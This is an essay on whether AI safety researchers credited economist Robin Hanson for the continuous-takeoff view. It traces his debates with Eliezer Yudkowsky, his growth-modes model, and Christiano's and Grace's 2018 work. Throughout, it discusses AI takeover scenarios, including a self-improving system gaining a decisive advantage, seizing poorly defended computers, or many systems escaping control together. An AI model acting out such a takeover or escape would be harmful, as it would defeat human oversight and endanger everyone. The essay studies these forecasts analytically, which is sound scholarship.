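# Did AI safety researchers credit Robin Hanson when they turned to continuous takeoff?

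## The takeoff dispute and what counts as credit

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to having overwhelming ones. Some people who expect a takeoff think one project's system will pull far ahead of all others within months or even hours. Others expect a broad acceleration involving many firms and countries, in which every powerful system follows one that was almost as powerful. The economist Robin Hanson argued for the broad acceleration in 2008 against Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was then one of the few people writing about the dangers of AI. Ten years later, several researchers who shared Yudkowsky's worry were also arguing for gradual takeoff. Did they credit Hanson, and did they owe him credit?

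### Four people and their positions

Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Hanson thought the AI revolution would resemble the agricultural and industrial ones, with many people improving many technologies over decades or centuries and building on earlier inventions. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), expected one AI project to pull suddenly ahead of the rest. They argued in a long series of blog posts, which Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects along with the transcript of an in-person rematch from 2011.

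Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI on alignment, getting AI systems to do what people intend, and later founded the Alignment Research Center. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that a slow takeoff was more likely and proposed measuring it by the growth of world output. He remained worried about AI. On the same day in February, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies how fast AI will advance and with what consequences, published *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018) to introduce a new page by her group. In that page, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), the group reported that no argument it had seen gave good reason to expect a large jump near artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI with roughly the breadth of human ability). The group called the question open because many thinkers disagreed.

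### Foom

Foom is the informal name for the breakaway. Hanson, its main critic, gave the fullest short definition in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017). He described a small team with one AI system, both tiny on a global scale. The team finds a big innovation in the system's architecture, and the improved system helps it quickly find several more, while the rest of the world, including rival AI teams, improves much less. Alternatively, the system crosses some natural threshold past which extra size brings disproportionate gains. Soon the system is better than everyone else combined at one key task, perhaps stealing resources or innovation itself. It uses that advantage to gather resources until it is more powerful than the rest of the world together. In Hanson's description, the whole process takes hours to months.

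Yudkowsky's own definition, which *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes from the debate, also includes a "fast, local increase in capability", on a scale of weeks or hours. His test of success is a little different, since the system must be far smarter than anything else around and able to quickly deliver technology that would take humans decades. But in both definitions the increase happens in one place, which is the part that matters most here.

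Hanson stressed that believing in foom takes more than believing that machines will become much smarter than people, that they will do so soon, or that a world full of smart machines will grow much faster than ours. Someone can accept all of that and still think that no small team could outrun everyone else. *AI Takeoff*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, notes that people sometimes call any AI takeoff a foom. That usage makes Hanson's position hard to state, because he denied the local breakaway but not rapid growth.

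The same page dates the start of takeoff from a capability threshold, often "human-level". Defining takeoff by its effects on the world works better for this dispute, since gradualists (people who expect continuous takeoff, however dangerous they think it is) care a great deal about what AI does before it reaches that threshold. AI Impacts makes the related point that the feedback loop of self-improvement might start well before anyone recognises a system as human-level in general.

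### Jumps, speed and dates

In a continuous takeoff, AI progresses without large jumps, so each system is preceded by slightly weaker ones with slightly smaller effects. A discontinuous takeoff involves a discontinuity, which AI Impacts defines as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above the level expected from past progress. The group measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it achieves at once. For example, computer chess had a discontinuity of a bit over five years in 2007. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare across technology, and AI Impacts had verified about five such jumps.

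Whether progress jumps is a separate matter from how fast it goes and how soon it comes. A simple invented formula keeps them apart. Let the capability of the best AI system at time t, in years, be

C(t) = C₀ · 2^((t − T)/d)

where T is the date at which capability reaches some starting level C₀, and d is the time it takes to double. The speed is in d and the date is in T. A jump is a moment at which C suddenly multiplies by some factor J, and its size in years of earlier progress is d · log₂ J.

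If d is one month, capability grows by about 2.3% a day, with no jump anywhere on the curve. It rises 4,096-fold in a year and almost 17 million-fold in two, so this takeoff is both continuous and very fast. By contrast, suppose capability in a field doubles every ten years and then quadruples overnight. That is a discontinuity equal to twenty years of progress at the old rate, which is very large by the standards of AI Impacts, but if the old trend resumes, the next doubling still takes a decade. Moving T from 2030 to 2130 changes only the dates in these two examples.

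Some cases are hard to classify as continuous or discontinuous. Suppose capability has been doubling every two years and the doubling time then drops to one month. The curve bends but has no gap. Six months later capability has doubled six times, which would have taken twelve years at the old pace, so the field is eleven and a half years ahead of its trend, although no single step accounts for the lead. AI Impacts discusses a similar feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research, and says that it would not strictly be a discontinuity but might look much like one to the people living through it. So some of the disagreement over whether takeoff will be "continuous" may be about how closely to look at the curve.

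Martin (2020), in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, set out to distinguish discontinuous progress from progress that is fast but continuous, because writers so often conflated the two. Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023) probably illustrates the distinction best, with the example that the face of Mount Everest is continuous but you still wouldn't want to ski down it. Raemon (2024), in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, complained that "slow" and "fast" still led people to confuse smoothness with timelines, and preferred "smooth" and "sharp".

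Hanson's views show why it matters to separate when machine intelligence arrives from how quickly the economy grows afterward. His 2017 essay allowed that the relevant innovations might be many decades or centuries away. But he also expected, as Yudkowsky did, that an economy with machine intelligence would grow much faster than today's.

### Why safety researchers care

One reason is that weaker systems, if they come first, would give warning by changing the economy, and perhaps causing some smaller disasters, before any system can threaten everyone. KR (2020), in *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, expected such a world to be very strange well before it became dangerous, and judged slow takeoff likelier to end well overall, though not safer in every respect. How useful the warning is depends on speed. On the curve with a one-month doubling time, a system with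 one sixty-fourth of the dangerous level of capability appears only six months before the dangerous one. People might also get used to each small change and never treat any of them as a warning.

Whether researchers can rely on trial and error also depends on the shape of takeoff. If they have slightly weaker systems, they can try a safety method on them and fix it if it fails. Under foom they may get only one attempt, and Hanson agreed that safety would then depend more on starting from safe designs. Continuous progress allows repeated attempts, but it doesn't guarantee that there is time for them, or that a method that works on today's system will work on its successor. If testing a repair takes three months and capability doubles every month, systems will be eight times as capable by the time the test is finished.

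Continuity makes it less likely, but still possible, that one project will dominate. AI Impacts thinks a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough to overpower all rivals, arguably requires some large discontinuity. Without one, competitors are never far behind. But how far behind they are again depends on speed. On the fast curve, a three-month lead is also an eightfold lead, and a project that kept its work secret might exploit it.

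Hanson argued that firms, cities and nations are already more powerful, and in a sense smarter, than individuals, and that law, competition, social norms and politics mostly keep them in check. He concluded that unless one system could outgrow all of those at once, society at large had much less reason to spend effort on AI risk now. This was the part of his view that researchers worried about AI risk were least likely to accept. It can be challenged even if foom is unlikely, because many AI systems could escape control together, or the usual checks might not keep up with a fast but widely shared acceleration. A researcher could therefore credit Hanson's forecast about the shape of takeoff while rejecting the policy conclusion he drew from it.

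### Levels of credit

Suppose that in 1990 an imaginary geologist, Ruth Amsel, argues that a river port will silt up slowly, against an engineer named Lind who expects one great flood to close it. Twenty years later a blogger comes out for the slow view. The blogger might treat Amsel in any of these ways:

- Not named: "Some of us have long suspected that the port will silt up bit by bit."
- Named as a party to the debate: "Amsel and Lind have argued about the port for years, and I lean towards the slow view."
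- Cited for an argument: "As Amsel points out, every flood leaves a little more mud than the dredgers can remove."
- Acknowledged as first or as an influence: "Amsel made this case in 1990, and her essay changed my mind."

The scale measures how specific the credit is, regardless of praise. A writer who cites Amsel's argument about the mud in order to refute it gives more specific credit than one who names her warmly without saying what she argued. Credit can also be inaccurate. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which is based on a rereading of the 2008 exchange, warns that the positions people remember from it are "somewhat different" from the ones the two men held. A later text that thanks Hanson for predicting a slow arrival of AI names him but misstates his view.

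### Priority, influence and vindication

Priority belongs to whoever published a claim or an argument first. Influence means that later authors took it from that person, directly or through somebody else. Vindication means that events bore the claim out. People easily confuse the three, and can feel that someone who turned out to be right must have been denied credit if others now say the same thing.

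In the port example, a person can have priority, influence or vindication without the other two. If nobody reads Amsel's essay and a flood closes the port in 2015, she has only priority. If a newspaper columnist borrows her argument and persuades the harbour board just before that flood, the columnist has influence but was neither first nor right. If the port does silt up slowly, even a diarist who privately recorded that already familiar prediction in 2005 is vindicated.

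Publication dates can settle who made an argument first. In 2016 J. Storrs Hall, a writer on AI, posted a passage from his forthcoming book in a comment on Luke Muehlhauser's website. In it he recalled arguing against a self-improving takeoff "a decade ago" in his book *Beyond AI*, which places him in print before the 2008 debate. So even if Hanson preceded Christiano and Grace, that alone would not make him the first sceptic of foom.

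Influence is harder to establish. The best evidence is an author's own statement. The next best is a distinctive detail that appears in both texts, such as an unusual example or a particular sequence of steps in an argument. A shared conclusion is weak evidence, because two people who look at the same history of technology may well reach it independently.

Hanson's claims have to be judged separately, so a gradualist can credit him on takeoff without defending his views on emulations, which are minds made by copying particular human brains into computers. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* favors Hanson on whether AI systems would come to share designs and learned content, and Yudkowsky on whether AI would arrive before emulations. In his comment, Hall similarly thought Hanson was probably right that there would be no foom, but found the case for emulations shaky.

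### What citations can't settle

An essay that doesn't mention Hanson proves little by itself, because its author may discuss him at length in the comments, in an interview or in the next essay. A fair judgement has to consider these together. Much of this literature consists of blog posts, which aren't expected to survey earlier work as academic papers are. Many posts give credit through a hyperlink on an ordinary phrase, and that credit can be lost in a printed copy.

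Some texts collect arguments without tracing where they came from. Grace described the AI Impacts list this way in AXRP's *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021), a podcast interview, saying that her group had written down "all the arguments we've heard around" and the replies it could think of. The page presents the argument from an intelligence explosion, the idea most closely tied to Yudkowsky's side, without naming anyone who had made it. When a page like that omits a name, the omission reflects the format more than the person's standing.

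According to Alexander, thousands of blog readers followed the 2008 debate, so a writer addressing them in 2018 might have thought it unnecessary to say who had held which view. That may be a good excuse for the omission, but a newcomer who reads the argument with no name attached is likely to credit whoever wrote it down last.

Comparing how a single text credits different people avoids some of these difficulties. Leaving out Hanson's name is weak evidence of neglect if an essay names nobody, but it needs explaining if the essay names Yudkowsky for the case in favour of foom and then sets out Hanson's reply without attribution.

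## What Hanson argued, and who answered him, 1998–2017

Hanson's expectation of a broad takeoff came from his research on very long-run economic growth. He was arguing with Yudkowsky about explosive growth in 1998, ten years before their better-known debate on the blog Overcoming Bias. He wasn't the only one then to doubt that the world would change overnight.

### Growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted a simple model to two million years of world economic output. Nobody kept accounts for most of that time, so he relied largely on the economic historian Brad De Long, who had inferred past output from population estimates. Population is a plausible guide to output for most of this period because, until the last century or two, most people lived near subsistence and more output mainly meant more people.

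In the model, the world economy grows at a steady exponential rate for a very long time and then switches to a much faster one. Hanson called each of these eras a growth mode. To describe the switch, he combined the output x of the old mode with the output y of the new one:

C(x, y, a) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The number a controls how abrupt the switch is. At a = 1, the formula is x + y. When a is very large, the economy jumps to the new mode as soon as that mode is bigger than the old one, and when a is close to zero, the change is very gradual. The best fit had a = 2.4 for the switch from hunting to farming and a = 0.094 for the switch from farming to industry. Hanson explained the difference by suggesting that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labor, while farming and industry complemented each other.

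He also tried a plain sum of exponentials. His revision of May 2000 gives these doubling times for world output:

| Growth mode | Preferred model | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | 860 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 15 years |
| Next mode, if there is one | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | about 2.6 weeks to 4 years |

The projection assumes that the next mode will speed up growth about as much as earlier modes did. In the preferred model, the doubling time halved 7.9 times between hunting and farming, and 7.2 times between farming and industry. Hanson took a third case from the fossil record, where the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, a doubling time 7.3 halvings longer than that of hunting. Halving industry's doubling time of 6.3 years another 7.3 times gives about two weeks for the next mode.

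This result is fragile, since it rests on three ratios, one of which isn't about an economy. The plain sum fitted the data nearly as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%, and it allowed a doubling time of up to four years. In the abstract of another version of the paper, Hanson wrote that the evidence only "weakly suggests" a new mode, with a doubling time in days. There may also be no separate modes to extrapolate from. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky called Hanson's paper the main attempt he knew of to explore the idea of separate modes, but allowed that growth might simply have accelerated continuously.

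The model's dates are even less reliable. When Hanson fitted the preferred model only to data up to 1900, it put the full arrival of industry at about 2060, compared with 2020 using the complete data. It also predicted 22-fold growth over the twentieth century, when actual growth was 37-fold. The estimated doubling time of industry hardly changed, and Hanson concluded that the model was better at predicting speeds than dates. His own dates also varied between papers. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he argued from the supply and demand of investment capital that historical trends might bring very fast growth in another century and a half, while the growth-modes paper pointed to some time within the next century.

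The change Hanson described would be fast. On a sample curve he drew, a new mode first has a noticeable effect on growth in 2041, and by 2047 the world economy has grown by a larger factor than it did from two million BC to 2040. Hanson also used the word "discontinuity," which later gradualists would argue against. Quoting his 2008 magazine article on the economics of the singularity, he repeated its prediction of a "societal discontinuity" more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He added that this was a bit too bold, and that his last draft had said only that such a change "may" come.

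Hanson expected brain emulations to bring about the new growth mode. An acquaintance of his attacked this part of the argument in a blog post (Econlib, 2008). He thought a brain depends on everything its body has experienced, and wrote that an emulator that had never lived in his body couldn't direct it to catch a baseball. But the growth modes don't depend on this part, so a reader can take the economic history seriously without accepting Hanson's claim about emulations.

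The growth modes also do not rule out foom. In Hanson's model, a new mode begins as a small sector inside the old economy, grows at its own rapid rate, and ends up as nearly the whole economy. The curve would look the same if one project owned that sector. Hanson therefore needed further reasons to think the new sector would have many owners, and he gave most of them in his arguments with Yudkowsky.

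### Many small steps

The first of these arguments took place in September 1998, in a discussion Hanson organized about the singularity, a term the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge used for the upheaval he expected after the creation of superhuman intelligence. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) lists 34 people Hanson invited to comment, including Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Thirteen commented, and a two-week open debate followed on the Extropians email list.

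Yudkowsky thought that AI would advance through a few "big wins". In a message headed *Singularity*, Hanson answered that if half a dozen insights accounted for most AI progress, someone could write them on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. He thought this was far from true, and that most of the skill must therefore lie in many small insights that take years to pick up.

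Yudkowsky (1998) replied with an example from biology, citing new work by a researcher named Orr, who challenged the theory that evolution proceeds by many tiny mutations. That is weak evidence about software, though it does show that small steps aren't a universal rule. John Clark, another member of the list, saw that small steps can still come very quickly, and he asked a better question: even if AI needs a billion small insights, what happens if the rate of discovery rises astronomically? Hanson answered, in the selection of posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), that he would first have to hear why anyone expected such a rise.

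Ten years later, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson made the point with an imaginary business plan. A company called UberTool asks a venture capitalist for millions. It plans to improve a set of tools, use the improved tools to make further improvements, and keep the results to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked readers what would convince them that the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding. His book with Yudkowsky begins with this example.

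His real example was Douglas Engelbart, who came closer to this plan than anyone else Hanson knew. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 he showed an audience of a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He understood what was coming long before most people, and he had a skilled team and years to work. Yet the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that a trip forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that tools that work well need thousands of small insights from a large community of people who build and use them.

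Yudkowsky objected that farming, which Hanson counted among the great accelerations, set "too low a standard" for comparison. He asked what separated Engelbart from two earlier successful takeovers of the world. He didn't mean farming or industry; one of the two was the arrival of human brains. He thought the difference was mostly "recursivity", which he defined as the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. A better text editor helps a programmer write a better text editor but leaves the programmer's brain as it was, whereas an AI that rewrites itself changes the system doing the rewriting.

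Engelbart's example is therefore good evidence against expecting any team with improving tools to take over, but much weaker evidence about self-improving AI. It is also only one example, and a shortage of money helped stop him.

### Knowledge and design

Hanson's second premise was that an AI's abilities depend more on what it knows than on one clever design. He relied on Douglas Lenat, who built EURISKO, a program Yudkowsky had cited as a big win. In the same 1998 message, Hanson complained that Yudkowsky had ignored Lenat's own conclusion from EURISKO, which was that researchers had already found most of the big wins and that progress now meant collecting a great many small chunks of knowledge. Lenat had acted on this by starting Cyc, a project to collect that knowledge. Hanson returned to the subject in a 2008 post titled "I Heart Cyc".

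If Lenat was right, a project with a brilliant new design still has to acquire a vast stock of knowledge before it can compete. People can also buy, sell and copy knowledge, so rivals may soon match the leader's stock. If design matters most, one project could discover something that multiplies the value of what it already knows, and so beat rivals that know more.

Yudkowsky relied on reasoning about AI design, including his own designs. Hanson asked him in 1998 where his conclusions came from, if not from analogy with other cases of growing intelligence. Yudkowsky (1998) replied, "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work". In another message he estimated that, given as much computing power as a human brain and the help of a Manhattan Project, he could have an AI with superhuman scientific abilities running within five years, and that the singularity would follow between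 one hour and one year later. He never had those resources, so the claim remains untested, and Hanson had no way to check it.

### An AI that improves itself

Recursive self-improvement, the idea that an AI might get better at making itself better, was behind both disagreements. Yudkowsky described a "seed AI" that gets better at rewriting its own code as it becomes more intelligent. The better code makes it more intelligent on the same hardware, and it can then rewrite the code again. In a passage that Hanson (1998) quoted in reply, Yudkowsky called the point at which the gains begin to produce further gains the Transcend Point.

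His clearest illustration used computer speed. Suppose that human researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, and that computers equal to humans then take over the research. They need two years for the next doubling. After that they think twice as fast, so the following doubling takes one year, the next takes six months, and so on. Since

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4

the speed becomes infinite after four years.

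In the posts that Finney and colleagues wrote, Hanson objected that nothing like this scenario had happened when research effort grew before. The world's population had tripled since 1930, he said, but the doubling time of computer hardware hadn't shrunk to match. If the number of hardware researchers doubled next year, nobody would expect the doubling time to halve. Yudkowsky conceded that the scenario wasn't plausible as it stood, and said it was an illustration of positive feedback rather than a technical argument. But he considered it too cautious, because it left out nanotechnology and any improvement in the quality of thought.

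Late that September, Hanson proposed a more useful model, which Yudkowsky (1998) quoted and answered. In it, an AI has a list of ideas for improving itself, and each idea either fails or makes it 10% better. As the AI improves, it can carry out each idea faster. But a sensible AI tries the easiest and most promising ideas first, so the remaining ones are harder.

Some invented numbers show how much the outcome depends on this. If the AI works 10% faster after every success, and each success takes 5% more work than the last, every round is about 4.5% shorter than the one before. An unlimited number of rounds would then fit into 22 times the length of the first, which amounts to an explosion. If each success instead takes 15% more work than the last, every round is about 4.5% longer than the one before, and progress keeps slowing down. Nobody in 1998 had measurements that could show which assumption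 was more realistic.

Fifteen years later, Yudkowsky (2013) treated this as an open research problem. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he asked what returns an AI would get from reinvesting its intelligence in itself, and proposed that each side write down its return curve in a form that history could contradict. Hanson had demanded something close to this in a later message from the 1998 debate. He asked Yudkowsky to say precisely what he meant by "short time" and "rapidly", and wondered why he himself couldn't find a single published analysis in favor of explosive growth.

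The same message shows how differently the two men measured takeoff. Yudkowsky wrote that he didn't know or care about rapid growth of the world economy. He expected a particular event, the creation of a superintelligence with a billion times the raw power of a human. Hanson replied that machines already beat people by that much at arithmetic. He thought the natural test of intelligence was the income it could earn, and the natural way to tell when the change had come was economic growth. In 2018, Christiano also measured takeoff by world output.

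### Leaks, trade and rivals

Hanson's third premise concerned rivals, because a self-improving AI may not leave everyone else behind if they accelerate too. On the fourth day of the 2008 debate's opening posts, he listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor in an industry will outdo the others. The gap tends to widen if competitors start with very different resources, if each win makes the next one easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. He called this last one lumpy design, and "lumpiness" became his usual word for progress that comes in a few large steps. The gap tends to narrow if firms buy inputs from one another, if they use common standards, or if leaked information lets others copy the leader.

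He then applied the list to history. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any other form on Earth. Farming and industry also produced winners and losers, but the results were much less unequal. Hanson attributed the difference mainly to leaks. By the time of farming and industry, people could copy one another's methods far more easily, partly because they had more standards in common. He thought this was a good sign for the next transition. This reasoning, which the growth paper lacked, explains why the next fast-growing sector might not belong to one owner.

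Yudkowsky first complained about the title, "Friendliness Factors", because he used "Friendly" for an AI with good goals, while Hanson was discussing whether one competitor would dominate. He suggested "Local vs. Global Takeoff" instead. After Hanson reworded a sentence, Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and added some of his own. He argued that AI projects with very different designs will differ more in their results and have less use for one another's work. Projects with different values, each hoping to be first to a great prize, will also have less reason to share. And while many people can use a good design at once, an AI that seizes poorly defended computers on the internet can keep other AIs from using them.

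Hanson added many of these suggestions to his list. He balked at recursivity, which he wasn't sure he understood, and he didn't see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools. Hanson and Yudkowsky largely agreed on which factors mattered but disagreed on how much each did. Copying takes time, so Hanson's argument about leaks is weakest in the case that worried Yudkowsky most, where the leader improves faster than anyone can copy it.

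### Gradualists before 2008

People were arguing for a gradual takeoff even before J. Storrs Hall's book, which itself came out before the 2008 debate. In September 1998, Vinge used the terms "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" to sort possible futures. He described one of them, in which people and networks slowly merge into a kind of superorganism, as probably a very "gentle" takeoff, though he thought a very hard takeoff was the most likely outcome.

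Max More, a philosopher, took part in Hanson's discussion. He was sure that people would build human-level AI but doubted that drastically superintelligent machines would follow immediately. Even if superintelligence did appear suddenly, he expected its effects on the world to be continuous, because it would need money and would have to work with slower people and organizations. He predicted a surge instead of a singularity. His forecast was similar to Hanson's, but he based it on friction in the economy, while Hanson claimed that innovations come from everywhere.

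Damien Sullivan argued on the email list that companies were already superhuman, since they build Boeing 747s and no single person can fully understand one. He also wrote that computers had been helping engineers design faster computers for years, and that he could see why this would lead to exponential growth but not why the growth would be explosive. Hanson made a similar comparison in 2017, when he wrote that most firms and nations are already smarter than most individuals.

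Anders Sandberg, a Swedish futurist whom Hanson had also invited, came closest to the idea behind the 2008 list. He asked whether technology would advance faster than it spread, which might leave one small group totally dominant, and he proposed comparing the forces that increase such differences with those that even them out. The anthology *The Transhumanist Reader* reprinted the discussion (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013), so More and Sandberg were in print alongside Hanson well before 2018.

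The best-known futurists of the time are harder to place. Hanson's growth paper cites Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil for a forecast of when computers will replace most human labor, which is some time after desktop machines match the brain, in roughly the mid-2020s. Yudkowsky counted Moravec as a believer in the "Strong" singularity, and said he couldn't think of a major technologist who knew about the strong version and preferred the "Soft" one. Hanson wasn't convinced that they all meant the same thing by it. Kurzweil came up in June 2002 on SL4, a mailing list about the singularity, but Yudkowsky (2002) complained in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* that Kurzweil only wanted to predict the event and never thought of influencing it.

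Hanson didn't invent the gradual view, but he added three things to it. He gave it numbers by tying the next transition to the size of earlier ones. He distinguished how fast the whole economy would grow from how far any one project would get ahead, which let him predict extremely fast growth and still reject foom. And he worked out in detail what would make a leader's advantage large or small, a question Sandberg had only raised. People on the list already connected the view with him. In 1998 Yudkowsky posted a parody of the Bible in which the singularity reveals itself to each expert in the terms of his profession. Hanson, the economist, learns that it will proceed "at a rapid but knowable pace, like all other revolutions".

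### What a researcher could find by 2018

Yudkowsky's own institute, MIRI, made Hanson's case easy to find by publishing their debate as a free book in 2013. Hanson wrote 30 of its 62 chapters and Yudkowsky 27. The rest include two guest posts by Carl Shulman, one by James Miller, the transcript of the 2011 rematch and a summary by Kaj Sotala. The book ends with its longest piece, Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which runs to roughly 150 pages.

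Hanson also kept writing on the subject. Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* lists posts from 2009, 2011 and 2013, and *Our Future*, Arjun Panickssery's collection of Hanson's posts, includes several more, among them "A History Of Foom" and "I Still Don't Get Foom".

In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which brought AI risk to a wide audience. Its first chapter cites Hanson by name for the doubling times of hunting, farming and industry, along with the projection that a comparable new mode would double the world economy about every two weeks. On this report's scale of credit, that counts as a citation for an argument, but only for the one about growth modes, which Bostrom used to show that very rapid change has precedents. A reader who knew Hanson only from those pages might think he supported the case for an intelligence explosion.

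Some of the people who later wrote about takeoff knew Hanson or his work first-hand. Overcoming Bias began as a group blog, and Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of its posts until Yudkowsky moved to LessWrong in 2009, according to the Alignment Forum's *Overcoming Bias* page. Katja Grace also wrote for the blog, so she very likely knew Hanson's position well before she founded AI Impacts, though this doesn't show that she got her own position from him. Bostrom had taken part in the 1998 discussion, and by 2013 Hanson was a research associate at the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed.

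The clearest acknowledgment of Hanson's influence concerns economics. In an essay on long-run growth published by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker that funds work on AI risk, the author names Hanson's growth paper as an influence and credits Hanson as the first to study economic output, and not just population, over such a long span. This is the highest level of credit, but it applies to Hanson's work on growth modes, not to his argument against foom.

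By August 2017 Hanson thought people had stopped arguing about foom and now took it for granted. He wrote on Overcoming Bias that AI risk had become "something of an industry", with more going on than he could follow. After a bit of searching, he wrote that foom was still, as far as he could tell, the main reason for society to worry about AI now. Yet he found almost no recent discussion of how likely it was, and nothing as deep as his exchange with Yudkowsky. Even Bostrom, he said, "basically just assumes the scenario".

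That description is too harsh on Bostrom, who gave one chapter to the speed of an intelligence explosion and another to whether the leading project would gain a decisive advantage. It is fairer to everyone else. Hanson did allow that society could have one other main reason for concern, if it wanted to keep all future generations under the tight control of the present one. He thought this problem was very hard and not obviously worth solving. On August 4 he added to the post a Twitter poll on why AI risk should be a priority now. It offered three reasons, of which only the first requires foom: one AI takes over the world, the future drifts toward bad values, or property rights collapse.

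In a comment below the post, someone who is almost certainly Hanson replied to a reader by arguing for waiting, because people would be in a much better position to learn to control such systems once they existed. The systems would "start small and weak and gradually increase in ability", and if they could keep the peace among themselves, people could use the friendlier ones to help control the rest.

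## 2018: Christiano and Grace make the gradualist case

Grace and Christiano both published cases for continuous takeoff in February 2018, but with different aims. Grace wanted to revive a stalled debate. In her introduction to the AI Impacts page, she called it disappointing because it had changed few minds and settled little. Much of the evidence existed only in personal conversations, so she started a written collection of reasons to expect a jump near AGI. Christiano also went through other people's arguments for a fast takeoff, but he was defending his own forecast as well.

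### Measuring takeoff by economic growth

Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) quote this test in a chat transcript in which Yudkowsky goes through the essay and objects to most of it. If output doubles in four years, it grows at a yearly rate g such that

(1 + g)^4 = 2

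which makes g about 19%. Output that doubles in one year grows by 100%. At 3% a year, which is close to the world economy's usual pace, a doubling takes about 23 years. Some invented growth figures show how the test works:

| Growth in years 1 to 4 | Output after four years | Growth in year 5 | Slow takeoff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18%, 20%, 25%, 40% | 2.5 times as large | 100% | Yes |
| 3%, 3%, 5%, 10% | 1.2 times as large | 100% | No |
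| 1%, 3%, 10%, 32% | 1.5 times as large | 100% | No |

In the first row, four years of extraordinary growth come before output doubles in a single year. In the second, the economy looks almost normal until shortly before that doubling. In the third, the growth rate roughly triples every year without a jump, but the economy still accelerates too quickly to pass Christiano's test. A takeoff can therefore be continuous without being slow in his sense.

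Christiano's four-year interval must also end before the one-year interval begins. When he posted a shorter version on the forum LessWrong, one reader at first took the claim to be true by definition, because an economy that doubles in one year has normally also doubled over the four years ending with that one. In the second row, for example, output grows 2.4-fold from the start of year 2 to the end of year 5.

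Several readers disliked the word "slow". In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had used it for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries, and called a takeoff of months or years "moderate". Christiano asked in reply how to classify an economy that doubles in 16 years, then 8, then 4, then 2. The sequence takes 30 years, but the last two doublings take only six. He thought definitions like Bostrom's made more sense to people who imagine AGI as one discrete thing than to people who imagine a process with growing effects.

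Christiano told readers that he expected months, not years, between AI that is better than humans at everything and the singularity. He also expected that if people hadn't solved alignment, they would already have died before either happened. In the essay, he wrote that policymakers would have time to respond to a slow takeoff, but only a few years, and that they could easily fail without preparation.

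Daniel Kokotajlo later checked the test against history for AI Impacts. The world economy has never doubled in a year, so he looked for longer periods in which output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. One candidate was the three centuries after 1300. Output doubled in that time but hadn't doubled in the 1,200 years before. Kokotajlo decided this didn't technically qualify, because output had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Output had also fallen between 1100 and 1300, so some of the later growth may have been recovery.

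AI Impacts did find two precedents, roughly around the agricultural revolution. When someone raised them with Christiano, he accepted that he had been wrong on this point, but he distrusted the figures and expected later revisions to make the accelerations less abrupt. He had reason to distrust them, because the early figures combine population estimates with an assumption that output per person hardly changed. The precedents are therefore only weak evidence against any claim that such an abrupt change has never happened.

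A more serious objection is that AI might become dangerous without showing up in economic statistics. Yudkowsky and Christiano record that Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. He thought regulation would keep much useful AI out of the economy until then. He said that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day does little good if approval and other bureaucracy take up the rest of the time. On this view, weaker AI systems could come first without doubling world output. The test still separates the two men's forecasts, because Yudkowsky was willing to argue that no four-year doubling would come first.

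### The slightly worse version

Christiano argued that it is easier to work out how to do a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so if many people are trying to build powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one first. He also argued that this slightly worse AI would transform the world almost as much, in both economic growth and military power. By the time anyone has the strongest system, then, other people will already have systems that are nearly as strong, and the world will already be very different from how it was in 2018.

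"Worse" can mean slower, more expensive or less general. If the first AI able to do an engineer's whole job costs fifty times as much as an engineer, some firms will still use it for urgent work, and its price will probably fall before it replaces engineers everywhere. One forum reader described the argument in terms of trade-offs, such as the one between a system's speed and how many kinds of task it can handle. On this reading, the best available combinations improve gradually, even if one quality jumps. Christiano agreed that this summarized his position accurately.

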